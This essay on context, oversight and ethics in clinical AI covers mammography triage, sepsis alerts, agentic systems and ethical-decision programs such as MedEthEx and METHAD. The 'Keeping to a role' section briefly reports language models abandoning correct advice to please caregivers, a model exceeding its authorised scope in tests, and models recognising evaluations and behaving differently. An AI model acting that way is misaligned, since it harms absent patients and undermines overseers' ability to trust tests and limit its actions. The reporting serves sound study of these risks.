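A large clinical study used a mild form of deferral. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Software from the company Vara tagged 56.7% of the examinations as normal, flagged the most suspicious 1.5%, and gave no assessment of the rest. If a radiologist judged a flagged examination to be clear, the software marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look. Two radiologists still read every examination, so the software only influenced where they directed their attention.

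After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. They recalled women for more tests at about the same rate (37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it). The requests for a second look led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the software had tagged as normal.

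The benefit may be smaller than it appears from these numbers. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination, and the unadjusted rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0. Some of the researchers work for Vara. About 60% of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts and may never cause harm. Finding more cancers is a proxy for preventing deaths, and a rather weak one for this kind of cancer.

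Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Compared with screening without the software, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher, recalls would have been 15% lower, and radiologists would have had less than half as many examinations to read. However, the women with those 20 cancers would have been told their results were clear.

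The number of such women depends on the cut-off for "normal", and Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, say it is still unclear how to set it. A single cut-off may not suit every clinic. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* estimated a separate threshold for each of three X-ray machines and one for all three combined.

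### Adjusting to the setting

Software can adjust to its setting without retraining by looking up which machine took an image and applying that machine's threshold. In *One Patient, Many Contexts*, Li, Reis and colleagues (2025) want medical models to adjust in this way to nearly everything that varies between clinics. *Nature Medicine* published a version of their article in February 2026 as *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts*.

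They aim to prevent contextual errors, including those in which a model has the relevant context but misinterprets it. In one of their examples, a patient with severe symptoms comes to an emergency department. She has a referral to a cancer specialist but has never gone, and she often misses routine visits. Reminding her to book the appointment, the obvious response, is useless if she lives far from the clinic, has no transport and can't take time off work.

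(Li and colleagues suggest giving such a patient a chatbot that monitors her symptoms at home and reports to her doctors. This could help, but it doesn't get her to the specialist. A hospital that knew why she stayed away might do better to send a car, so a system can have the right context and still make a poor recommendation.)

Li and colleagues call their remedy context switching. A model would change during use how it reasons, according to the medical specialty, the population, the task, the data available, local practice and who is asking. It wouldn't need new training, because it would apply what it has already learned in a different way.

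For a single fact about the setting, the arithmetic is easy:

odds after a test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

Suppose a test for tuberculosis is positive in 90% of people who have the disease and 10% of people who don't, which gives a positive result a likelihood ratio of 9. In a district where one in ten patients with a cough has tuberculosis, a positive result moves the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, so the patient has a 50% chance of having it. Where one in 100 has it, the odds go from 1:99 to 1:11, and the chance is about 8%. A narrow system can make this adjustment if somebody gives it the local rate.

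Taking in context is harder when nobody has specified which facts about a place should count. Li and colleagues also describe the opposite error, in which patients with similar illnesses get different scores only because they live in different regions. A region's name can stand for how common a disease is there, which should affect the score, or for how often local doctors order tests, which usually shouldn't.

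The proposal would need advances in three areas, one of which is data. Developers would have to collect records from many kinds of hospital and conversations between patients, nurses and doctors, and work with local experts who can explain why care differs. Li and colleagues also want a library of worked examples that show how an answer should change from one specialty to another. The hospital records may still lack much of the institutional context, because the standard vocabulary often has no code for it.

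The second is architecture. A model has to detect its setting and act differently because of it. It might classify a tumour from tissue slides when it has them, and from blood tests and notes when it doesn't. In a mixture of experts, a component called a gate sends each case to the submodels that suit it. A rash might go to one submodel trained on photographs and another trained on notes. Other designs use agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks with some independence, under a supervising agent that assigns the work. Li and colleagues warn that such systems can break down where one component hands over to another.

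Evaluation may be the hardest part. With 20 specialties, five kinds of user and 50 hospitals, there are 5,000 settings, and testing each with 100 cases would take 500,000 cases. Li and colleagues accept that nobody can train a model on every combination. They want tests to include combinations absent from the training data, but controlling what that data contained may not be feasible with very large models. They also suggest practical measures, such as whether patients reach the right specialist and keep their appointments.

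Li and colleagues' article is a perspective piece, and its clinical cases are illustrations. They did not build a context-switching model or try one on patients. No trial seems to have tested the whole idea yet, but researchers have tested an assumption it depends on, that models give better answers when somebody supplies the context.

The evidence is encouraging on average. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested 21 language models on difficult published cases, with and without a clinician's comments. Expert comments increased the share of cases in which the model listed the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and every model improved. Misleading comments reduced it by an average of 5.4 points, though one model's share fell by 29.8. Models that reasoned more before answering were harder to mislead. For GPT-5, the drop was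 10.4 points without reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at the higher reasoning settings.

Some of the improvement may have come from models repeating what the expert already suspected. Doctors most need help when their suspicions are wrong, but in those cases their comments make the models worse.

Models also respond to context that nobody meant to supply. Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Updates*, asked four models to divide a scarce medical resource between two people, then added one sentence about a patient and asked again. For three of the models, the effect of the new sentence depended on whether the model's earlier answer was still in the conversation, and keeping or removing that answer often led to shifts in opposite directions. A hospital that used such a model could change who gets treated by changing how much of the conversation the software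 keeps.

### A general model around a narrow score

A hospital can keep the narrow score and add a general-purpose model that reads it alongside other information, rather than making one model adapt to everything. For the homeless man with no phone, a language model could read the hospital's policy on outreach visits, the notes that mention his shelter, and the instructions for the score, which state that it doesn't use housing data. The language model would then send his name to the outreach team, even though his readmission score would still be 0.22.

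Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) tested a real system of this kind in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*. They added a language model to COMPOSER, the sepsis model that can answer "indeterminate". It works like this:

1. COMPOSER calculates a risk score between 0 and 1 from measurements such as blood tests and pulse.
2. If the score is above 0.75, nurses get an alert. If it is below 0.5, they don't.
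3. If the score falls between these limits, the language model searches the patient's notes for signs of sepsis and of illnesses that resemble it.
4. Separate calculators use those signs to rank the possible diagnoses.
5. Nurses get an alert if severe sepsis is in the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

The researchers ran the combined system in two emergency departments for six weeks in 2024 and analysed 754 visits. It caught 70.8% of sepsis cases, the same as COMPOSER alone, but raised the share of alerts that were correct from 25.1% to 58.2%. In a 20-bed unit, that would mean a false alarm about every six hours instead of every hour and a half. Two clinicians reviewed 50 of the remaining false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection, so some of these alerts were probably still useful.

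The language model caught only 34.4% of sepsis cases in the earlier records when it worked from the notes by itself. It was useful for adding information from the notes to a score that lacked them. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, a 2026 paper about appendicitis in children, recommends a similar division of labour in its title. The sepsis study was small, with 139 septic patients in the six weeks, and it measured the accuracy of the alerts rather than what happened to patients. The language model also had information only about the patient, not about staffing or hospital policy.

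Newer systems give the general model more control. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) describes Sentinel, an agent that uses software tools to sort readings from patients monitored at home. Its developers believe it is the first such agent used in direct patient care. They also acknowledge that accuracy often drops when models carry out clinical tasks with several steps instead of answering fixed questions.

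Giving a model more tools doesn't always improve its results. In *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2026), a system that could create its own sub-agents and then check its facts had the best overall result. But web searches and extra agents made little difference to some models and made others worse, apparently because weaker models wrote poor queries or misinterpreted what they found. Newer models coordinated the work better, so this problem may shrink.

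Each extra agent can also lose context. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 articles and identified "contextual blindness" as one of seven recurring problems. Coordinating agents summarise what they receive, often leaving out the unusual detail that should have decided the case. The next agent may then treat the summary as fact.

Suppose the shelter appears on page nine of the patient's notes, and four agents handle the case in turn. If each has a 95% chance of passing the detail on, it reaches the final summary about 81% of the time. In the other 19% of cases, the system would put a patient with no phone on a list of people to call, and nothing in the summary would look wrong. The COMPOSER system has a much shorter chain, which may be one reason it worked.

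Xie and colleagues' review can't show how often this happens, because it mostly collects arguments and eight of its 21 articles are reviews. The remedies it reports include recording the messages between agents in plain language, so that people can trace where a detail was lost, and having clinicians add context. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent should track how its uncertainty builds up over many steps and call in a person when it gets too high. This is also deferral, and it works only if the agent becomes more uncertain when context is missing. Handler, however, reports that models tend to commit strongly to one answer even when a case is ambiguous.

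### Keeping to a role

A general model that can follow a job description can also depart from it, but the readmission score can only return a number between 0 and 1, whatever anyone types into the patient's notes.

*When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested language models that advised people looking after someone else, such as a child or an elderly relative. It measured how often a model whose first advice was appropriate had switched to worse advice by the fifth turn of the conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol switched in 3.9% of cases when the follow-up questions were neutral. When the caregiver expressed a preference for an inferior option, the rate rose by 30 percentage points, to about a third. GPT-5.6 Luna's result was nearly the same.

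The models had given the right advice at the start, so ignorance doesn't explain why they changed it. They deferred to the user at the expense of the patient, who wasn't part of the conversation. It is hard to train this out completely without also making the models less able to benefit from an expert's comments.

Models can also go beyond what they have permission to do. In September 2026 Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a general-purpose model, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A written job description evidently doesn't guarantee that a very capable model will keep to it, though the tests weren't about health care and don't show how often a hospital's model would exceed its permissions.

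A hospital can enforce some limits outside the model. It could give the model an account that can read notes and add names to the call list but can't change a prescription or cancel an appointment. The model could still put the wrong names on the list.

The ability to recognise a setting also makes a model harder to test, because the model may recognise the test. Handler describes a review of more than 500 studies of medical AI, in which nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real patient data. Exam questions are easy to tell from a ward's records because they are tidy and complete and have one right answer. A model that switches to an exam style for such questions is doing what Li and colleagues want, without intending to deceive, but its marks are weak evidence of how it would behave on the ward. Developers can also design software to exploit the difference. In 2015 the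 US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests and ran their full pollution controls only during them.

Hospitals can avoid part of the problem by running a system on live patients with its output hidden from staff, as four health systems did with the old Epic sepsis model. The records look real because they are real, but nobody replies to the system, so the hospital still won't find out what it would say to an exhausted daughter asking for the fifth time whether her father can stop taking his tablets.

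## Can ethical judgement be built into such a system?

The daughter's question is only partly medical. If her father understands what the tablets do and no longer wants them, he may refuse them, even at some risk to his life. If he is confused, or a neighbour has told him that they cause blindness, somebody should talk to him again. Any answer that software gives her implies a position on whether to accept his refusal, even if nobody designed it to.

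Calling such software ethical may only mean that its outputs conform to ethical standards. For example, reminder software might stop reminding a patient who has clearly refused. A stronger claim is that the software represents ethical considerations explicitly, perhaps by storing a value for the patient's autonomy and comparing it with the expected harm. The strongest claim is that it understands those considerations, including why a patient's wishes about their own body matter. One line of code could make the reminder software conform, so good behaviour is weak evidence for the other two claims.

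Moor (2006), in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*, sorts machines in a similar way. An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose use has ethical consequences, so the readmission score is one. An implicit ethical agent, such as a cash machine or an autopilot, has safety designed into it. A heparin pump with a maximum dose would qualify. Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* describes an explicit ethical agent as having general principles that it adjusts or interprets to fit the situation. A full ethical agent, such as an adult human, makes ethical judgements about all sorts of situations and can often justify them.

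Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that the weaker kinds of ethical agent are not agents at all. A hospital can judge whether a system's advice is good without settling this dispute, but it may matter when someone has to be held responsible for a mistake.

### A rule learned from four cases

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, built an explicit system, MedEthEx, for a single dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment that a doctor or nurse recommended. Should the professional accept the refusal, or try again to change the patient's mind? (Forcing treatment on the patient isn't an option.)

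The system uses three duties from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a standard textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: non-maleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and respect for autonomy. It learns like this:

1. An ethicist scores how well each action meets each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the best result.
2. The ethicist says which action is right.
3. The program subtracts the wrong action's scores from the right one's.
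4. It searches for rules that cover all the right answers and none of the wrong ones, a technique called inductive logic programming.
5. The ethicist tries the rules on new cases, and the program revises them if they give a wrong answer.

| The patient refuses | Right action | Its advantage in avoiding harm, doing good and autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-held religious beliefs | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
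| A drug for the symptoms of a passing virus, because of false rumours | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
| Chemotherapy, having convinced himself that he has no cancer | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
| Simple surgery for a large facial growth, apparently because of depression | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

In the antibiotic case, accepting the refusal scores −2, −2 and +2, and trying again scores +2, +2 and −1, where the third score is for autonomy. The program learned that an action is preferable if its advantage in autonomy is at least 3, however much harm it does. Accepting a refusal has that advantage only when the patient's decision is fully autonomous, as it is here.

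If the only change is that the man refuses because he has heard that the antibiotic is poison, his decision is no longer fully autonomous, and accepting it scores +1 for autonomy instead of +2. The advantage falls to 2, so another of the learned rules applies and the system recommends trying again. The system is right to take his reason for refusing into account.

Under the rules, staff should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or give up a large benefit. The dilemma has only 18 possible combinations of scores. Staff should accept the refusal in 11 of them and challenge it in seven.

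Simple weights could not have produced this result. If avoiding harm has weight *h*, doing good has weight *g* and autonomy has weight *a*, then the antibiotic case requires 3*a* to be greater than 4*h* + 4*g*, and the chemotherapy case requires 2*h* + 2*g* to be greater than 2*a*. Autonomy would have to weigh over a third more than the other two duties combined to meet the first condition, but less than their combined weight to meet the second. No positive weights can do both, which supports Anderson and colleagues' decision to look for rules instead.

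A person must do much of the ethical work before MedEthEx starts. They have to judge whether the patient's refusal is fully autonomous, which is usually the hard part. The interface guides the user with questions, but the user still has to know the answers. The standard of correctness was also narrow, since the right answers came from a book by two bioethicists and from the team's own ethicist.

### Where the weights come from

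*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) covers a much wider range of cases, including abortion, consent by minors and the withdrawal of treatment. It presents METHAD, a system that recommends for or against a treatment. The IEAI, the Munich ethics institute that ran the project, says on its *METHAD* page that the aim is to develop a prototype of an "explicit ethical agent".

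Staff, together with the patient if possible, answer about 20 questions on matters such as the likely gain in life expectancy, the risks and the patient's capacity to decide. The answers feed into a small network called a fuzzy cognitive map, in which some nodes represent facts about the case and others represent beneficence, non-maleficence and autonomy. Each node multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and uses an S-shaped function to turn the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The nodes pass these numbers on, and the calculation repeats until the numbers settle. A final value near 1 means that the system strongly recommends the treatment, and one near 0 means that it strongly recommends against it.

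Consider a competent woman who refuses a blood transfusion that would almost certainly save her life. The real network has 54 connections, but a toy version with two is enough to show what the weights do:

output = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = (weight of benefit × benefit) − (weight of autonomy × refusal)

Her benefit and her refusal both have the maximum value of 1. If the weights are 3 for benefit and 2 for autonomy, z is 1 and the output is 0.73, so the system recommends treating her against her will. If the weight for autonomy is 5 instead, z is −2 and the output is 0.12, so the system recommends not treating her.

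A genetic algorithm, rather than anyone at the institute, set the system's actual weights. It started with random sets of weights and compared each set's recommendations with the ethicists' answers. It then combined the best sets, made a few random changes, and repeated this until the results stopped improving. The weights therefore depend on the cases the team collected and the answers it attached to them. The team took its cases from published collections. Where a book gave no answer, the institute's ethicists decided what a clinical ethics committee would most likely say.

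The first version wrongly favoured treating competent patients who had refused, with outputs between 0.3 and 0.6 higher than the ethicists' answers. In many of the training cases, a treatment with a large benefit and few side effects was the right choice, and the algorithm had apparently not learned that a refusal could override this. Meier and colleagues added variations of the cases in which autonomy was decisive. When a competent patient refuses life-saving treatment, the corrected system's output first jumps towards treatment, then falls as the refusal takes effect, and ends up against treatment.

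The correction worked because the team already knew the right answer. If the ethicists had been unsure or wrong about refusals, they would have had no reason to add those cases, and the original weights would have stayed.

To test METHAD, the researchers trained it on two-thirds of its 69 cases and compared its recommendations on the rest with the ethicists' answers. They repeated this with different splits.

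| Type of case | Cases | Agreement on unseen cases |
|---|---|---|
| Patient refuses treatment | 11 | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% |
| All | 69 | 75% |

The groups are tiny, so the percentages are rough. They also slightly overstate agreement, because an output of 0.55 counts as agreement even when the ethicists' answer was a definite 1. Still, the system did best on refusals, where ethicists mostly agree with one another, and did not do much better than chance on futile treatment, where doctors and families are more likely to want advice.

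METHAD is meant to give good advice, but it is built to predict what an ethics committee would say. The researchers accept that committees' decisions are not objectively right. More cases would make METHAD better at predicting those decisions, including the mistaken ones.

Neither system covers justice, the fourth principle in the textbook. In 2006 Anderson and colleagues hoped that bioethicists might agree enough about justice for a program to learn from them. Sixteen years later Meier and colleagues left it out because countries and philosophers disagree about what a fair distribution of care is. This is a serious gap for the narrow systems that hospitals use, because the liver score, the cost program and the scheduling software all decide who gets something scarce.

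### Ethics as a limit or a reward

Designers can also write an ethical requirement as a constraint. *Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming* (Brayé, Bricout and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the developers' plans rather than to the system's decisions about patients. The program calculates how far a team must reduce each risk to meet requirements such as transparency and non-discrimination.

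A panel of experts gives each requirement a limit, which is the most threat they will accept to it. They score each risk *j* by its likelihood and severity, which gives a number qⱼ. A table of weights mᵢⱼ records how strongly each risk bears on each requirement *i*. The threat to a requirement is a weighted average of the risks, and it must stay within the limit:

Σⱼ mᵢⱼ qⱼ / Σⱼ mᵢⱼ ≤ limitᵢ

The program looks for risk levels that meet every limit and keeps the lowest one as high as possible, so that the team doesn't pay for more safety than the panel asked for.

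Suppose the readmission score has two risks: nobody can explain its results (0.5), and it misses people with poor access to care (0.6). For non-discrimination, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8 and the limit is 0.3. The threat is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.58, which is above the limit. If the team reduces both risks to 0.3, the threat is exactly 0.3. No plan that meets the limit can keep both risks above 0.3, because a weighted average is never lower than its smallest part. This holds for any set of weights, so the highest level at which the smallest risk can stay is always the strictest limit the panel chose, or the nearest available score below it. The weights affect only how far the other risks can stay above that level.

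The panel must also choose how to combine likelihood and severity. A rare disaster (likelihood 0.1, severity 0.9) and a frequent nuisance (likelihood 0.9, severity 0.1) score the same if the panel averages or multiplies the two numbers. If it squares the severity before multiplying, the disaster scores nine times as high. Brayé and colleagues offer all three formulas and leave the choice to the experts. Their tests, on 810 randomly generated problems, compared the performance of different solvers and did not assess whether anyone's choices were wise.

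In reinforcement learning, designers can put ethical considerations into the reward. Suppose reminder software earns 10 points for every tablet the father takes and loses *p* points for each reminder after he has competently refused. If another reminder has a 30% chance of changing his mind, it earns 3 points on average, so the software will keep reminding him unless *p* is more than 3. If the tablet is vital and worth 1,000 points, *p* must be more than 300 to stop the reminders. This reward trades his right to refuse against the benefit of the treatment, so the penalty needed to protect that right rises with the benefit. MedEthEx's rule about fully autonomous refusals does not make this trade-off. A hard limit on reminders would also avoid it, provided that somebody records whether he is competent.

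The Munich institute also tested inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers the reward from what people do, so the designers don't have to choose *p*. But if the nurses on a ward habitually nag patients who refuse, the inferred reward will favour nagging.

### Norms from the people affected

All these methods take their ethics from experts or from existing practice. Lozano (2026) argues in *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation for Integrating Ethics into AI Clinical Decision Support Systems* that this cannot make a system legitimate, however well it performs. He still recommends one expert-based method, the agent-deed-consequence model, which *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements* (Coin and Dubljević, 2022) compares with METHAD. According to this model, people judge a situation by the character of the person acting, the act itself and its results. Designers would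 write many versions of a scenario, such as one in which a kind doctor overrides a competent patient's refusal and saves a life. Experts would score them and discuss their disagreements, and a program would learn from the scores.

Such a model describes how people judge, but people can judge badly. Lozano takes a standard of what is right from discourse ethics, a theory that the German philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas developed. Habermas's discourse principle holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a proper discussion. Anyone affected may take part in that discussion, question any claim and introduce new ones, and nobody may use pressure to stop them. His universalisation principle adds that everyone must be able to accept, without coercion, the foreseeable effects of people generally following the norm.

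For the reminder software, the hospital would have to involve patients, relatives, nurses and pharmacists before deciding what happens after a refusal. The pharmacist could use her knowledge of the drug as an argument, but it would not give her more say than the others. Lozano borrows three steps from the Spanish philosopher Adela Cortina: identify what the institution is for, study the particular setting in detail, and work out which values follow for that activity.

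The theory also affects what the software should display. Lozano draws on a review by Franziska Poszler and Benjamin Lange, who distinguish systems that guide users through a decision from systems that push them towards a fixed outcome. METHAD, with its 0.12, is closer to the second kind. A system of the first kind might ask the doctor whether anyone has explained the alternatives to the woman, and leave the two of them to decide. Poszler and Lange concluded that pushing people towards an outcome doesn't help them learn to reason about ethics.

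Discourse ethics is demanding, and Apel himself accepted that its ideal conditions rarely exist. A patient in a coma can't take part, so somebody has to guess what she could have agreed to, and the guess may be no better than an ethicist's. People may also talk for months and still disagree about who should get a liver. Lozano rejects letting experts decide for everyone else, but his practical advice is less radical than his theory because it relies on people trained in ethical reasoning.

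His basic complaint is fair, though. For *Integrating ethics in AI development*, Arbelaez Ossa, Lorenzini and colleagues (2024) interviewed 41 specialists in medical AI, who thought it was still unsettled who should decide what is acceptable. A few noted that developers may systematically leave out patients' views. One bioethicist worried about advice turning into "slow pressure to take the best treatment" when a patient could reasonably prefer another. METHAD's developers asked ethicists about the woman who refused blood, but they could also have asked people who share her religion.

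### The same case in different words

The wording of a case affects METHAD only if it changes the answers that staff enter. A language model reads the whole written description, so its advice could change because a nurse wrote "adamantly refuses" where a colleague would have written "declines".

A test of ethical judgement needs two kinds of paired cases. In one, the wording changes but the morally relevant facts don't, so the advice should stay the same. In the other, one relevant fact changes, such as whether a patient refusing treatment is delirious, and the advice should change too. A model that always recommends respecting the refusal would get every reworded pair right and every changed-fact pair wrong. A model that changes its advice in response to any change would do the opposite. A single accuracy score on ordinary cases could hide both problems.

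The tests by Gibson and colleagues and in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* found that models' advice could depend on what was left in the conversation or on what a caregiver preferred. This gives some reason to worry, but the tests concerned rationing and advice to caregivers, so they are only indirect evidence about how models handle refusals.

Deciding which changes are relevant is also an ethical judgement. Suppose the patient refuses blood because of a faith she was born into, and in the paired case she joined it last month. Anderson and colleagues count values that will probably change over time as a limit on autonomy, so by their standard the advice might rightly differ between the two cases. Another ethicist could see that difference as discrimination against converts and mark the advice wrong.

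### Does calculation favour utilitarianism?

Anderson and colleagues first programmed hedonistic act utilitarianism, the ethical theory that looks most like arithmetic. It says that the right action is the one that produces the most pleasure, minus displeasure, for everyone affected. In their program, named Jeremy after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, the user rates each person's pleasure from −2 to +2. The program multiplies each rating by a likelihood of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 and adds up the results.

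Suppose a man refuses treatment, and the user rates his feelings at −1 if doctors override him and +1 if they don't. His wife and daughter would each be very happy if he lived (+2) and very unhappy if he died (−2). All of these outcomes are very likely, so the program multiplies each rating by 0.8. Overriding him scores −0.8 + 1.6 + 1.6 = 2.4, and accepting his refusal scores −2.4. If he had no family, the scores would be −0.8 and 0.8, and the program would let him refuse. A patient's right to refuse treatment shouldn't depend on whether he has relatives, and the researchers moved on to a theory with several duties for reasons of this kind.

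Narayanan and colleagues argue that automation nevertheless pulls institutions towards utilitarian thinking, because it is much easier to calculate. Their example is the liver score. Many people feel that a patient born with liver disease deserves help more than someone whose drinking caused it, but no committee would want to set the penalty for drinking. The score ignores this difference, and it also ignores that some donors might prefer to help people in their own community. Years of life, however, are easy to count, and counting them looks neutral. If an institution adjusts those years for quality of life, disabled people can get lower priority. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* similarly argues that robots are easier to build around consequences than around duties or virtues.

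This is too strong as a claim about what machines can do. MedEthEx computes a duty that holds whatever the consequences, and the liver scheme itself reserves a tenth of livers for a list ranked by waiting time. Narayanan and colleagues have a good case about what committees will agree to, which is mostly what they are describing. They want the public to choose the rules, and don't oppose utilitarian ones as such. They also accept that writing the criteria down can help, because people can then argue about them. One reader replied that the older liver formula was a statistical rule too, and that a service with too few organs can't avoid having some rule. That answers an objection to rules in general, but not the objection that the public hasn't chosen this one.

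The numbers can also hide choices that have nothing to do with utilitarianism. In *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*, Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022) point out that researchers have produced more than 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, and that a system usually can't satisfy all the main ones at once. Suppose 40 of 100 patients in one group will return to hospital, and 20 of 100 in another. In each group, a risk score flags 75% of the patients who will return, and 75% of those it flags do return. But the score wrongly flags 10 of the 60 patients in the first group who would not have returned (17%), and only 5 of the 80 in the second (6%). A hospital that reports only the 75% figures has made a choice about fairness, perhaps without noticing.

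METHAD's developers can reply that their weights are open to inspection. An ethicist can look at the connection between capacity and autonomy and object if it seems too weak, whereas nobody can read the weights that a committee's members give to different considerations. But a committee can be asked for its reasons, while the only reason for a weight of 5 is that it fitted the cases.

### If the answers were always right

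If a later system gave the right advice in every case where a patient refused treatment, however unusual, it would never advise overriding a competent patient. The objection that it reasons like a utilitarian would then be much weaker.

The objection about who chose the standard would remain, because "right" has to mean right according to somebody. A patient could accept every recommendation and still resent that nobody asked people like her what the system should aim for. Few patients mind having no vote on drug doses, but that comparison is much weaker for questions without a factual answer, such as the order of a waiting list.

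Responsibility would be a smaller problem if the system made fewer mistakes, because most disputes about it begin with one. Lozano argues that a responsible agent must be able to intend an action and understand its likely consequences. He thinks software can do neither, so the clinician must answer for the decision, yet it is hard to hold her fully responsible for following a result she can't trace. Even accurate software can raise concerns. Lysaght and colleagues, whose work Lozano discusses, consider software that predicts which patients will survive intensive care. If a hospital adopts it mainly to save money, families have reason to fear that it measures what their relatives are worth. They would have less reason if the hospital wanted to spare dying patients useless treatment, even though the predictions might be the same.

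Holzinger (2023), in *Digital Transformation Needs Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, writes that AI can follow ethical rules but cannot make moral judgements or weigh values in complex situations. He gives little argument for this in his editorial and doesn't separate weighing values from understanding them. Tests can show whether a system weighs values well enough to give good advice, and METHAD already weighs them crudely. But as with the skin classifier's labels, renaming MedEthEx's three duties would change none of its answers, so its explicit principles don't show that it understands what they are about.

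A hospital can test a system on only a finite number of cases, so it cannot know that the system's behaviour is faultless. If it could, it might reasonably not care whether the system understands why a patient's refusal matters. People trust an experienced nurse in a situation that no exam covered partly because they believe she does understand this. She may notice that a woman refusing surgery looks at her husband before every answer, and ask him to wait outside. MedEthEx counts pressure from other people against a refusal, but only if somebody in the room has noticed it.

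## Who must know the context when the system does not?

The nurse who asks the husband to wait outside can do it because she is in the room, has a few minutes to spare and doesn't need anyone's permission. The person who checks a narrow system's output may work in another building, have 25 more outputs to check and have no power to change them. If a hospital expects people to supply the context that its software lacks, it has to choose those people and give them the time, facts and authority they need.

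### A role statement for the readmission score

A hospital can start with a role statement, a short document that describes a system's place in the institution. This one is for the hypothetical readmission score, and its numbers are invented.

| Topic | Statement |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which patients a nurse phones in the week after they go home. Nobody may use the score to delay a discharge, refuse a bed or compare wards. |
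| People who act on it | The discharge nurses on duty, who can make about 12 calls a day. |
| People it affects | Patients who get a call, patients who miss one because others ranked higher, and the relatives who look after them. |
| Information it lacks | Housing, a working phone, help at home, whether patients take their medicines, admissions to other hospitals, and how many nurses are on duty. |
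| Overrides | Any nurse may add a patient. A nurse who removes one must write down why. |
| Appeals | A patient, relative or family doctor can ask the charge nurse for a call. She answers the same day. |
| When to stop using it | Returns among patients nobody phoned differ from the prediction by more than a quarter in any month, the list arrives too late on three days running, or the hospital changes its records system or discharge policy. |
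| Changes to the target | Only the readmissions committee, which includes two former patients. |

The company that sells the score could not write this alone. Its staff know what the score predicts, but only the hospital knows that the list goes to nurses who can make 12 calls. The first row also makes a change of use easier to notice. If a bed manager starts using the score to decide who can go home, a colleague who has read the statement can object that nobody tested the score for that.

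The row on missing information is probably the most useful day to day, because it lists the facts a nurse should look for herself. The hospital could show it beside the score, since few people will reread a policy document between calls.

The stopping rule counts only patients whom nobody called, because a good phone call can keep a patient at home and make an accurate prediction look wrong. If the score predicts 200 returns among these patients in a month, chance alone will rarely move the total by more than about 27, so a difference of more than 50 needs an explanation.

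### Testing the score and overruling it

Before nurses see any scores, the hospital can run the software in the background for a month and compare its predictions with what happens. With 100 discharges a day, that gives about 3,000 patients and 300 returns, enough to check the average prediction.

A background run is much less informative about small groups. Perhaps 60 of the 3,000 patients have no home, and 20 of those return. The true rate for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 46%. Even this rough estimate would show that an average score of 12% was too low for them, but only if staff had asked patients where they were going to live, because the records don't contain that information. A background run also can't show that the list arrives after the nurses have left or that half the phone numbers are wrong. The nurses have to try making the calls to find that out.

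The hospital then has to decide who may overrule the score. If any nurse may add a patient but can make only 12 calls, the patient in twelfth place won't get one. That may well be right when the added patient is homeless and the twelfth has a daughter who is a doctor. The hospital should still record such swaps, because the patient who loses the call won't know to complain.

Where staff can reverse a decision in either direction, overrides may do more harm than good. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 of them but also reverses 4% of the 950 that were right. That adds 38 mistakes to the 20 she missed, for a total of 58 instead of 50. Her review would reduce errors only if she reversed fewer than about 3% of the correct outputs.

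### Do people catch the errors?

In the German breast-screening study, radiologists caught some of the software's misses, and the software helped them catch more of their own. But the study can't show what share of errors were caught, because its counts leave out cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

The review that Handler summarised is less encouraging, because clinicians in several of its studies followed advice they could have recognised as wrong. Nurses using the COMPOSER sepsis model responded to nearly every alert, but this is weak evidence about oversight because it doesn't show whether they judged each alert or simply obeyed it.

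Catching a contextual error requires information beyond the system's inputs. A radiologist who doubts a "normal" tag can look at the same image as the software, but a reviewer who sees only the readmission score and its inputs can't discover that the patient has no home, however carefully she thinks. She needs to read the notes, talk to ward staff or visit the bedside. The two clinicians who found suspected infections behind many of the sepsis system's apparent false alarms reviewed the cases afterwards, rather than while answering alerts during a shift.

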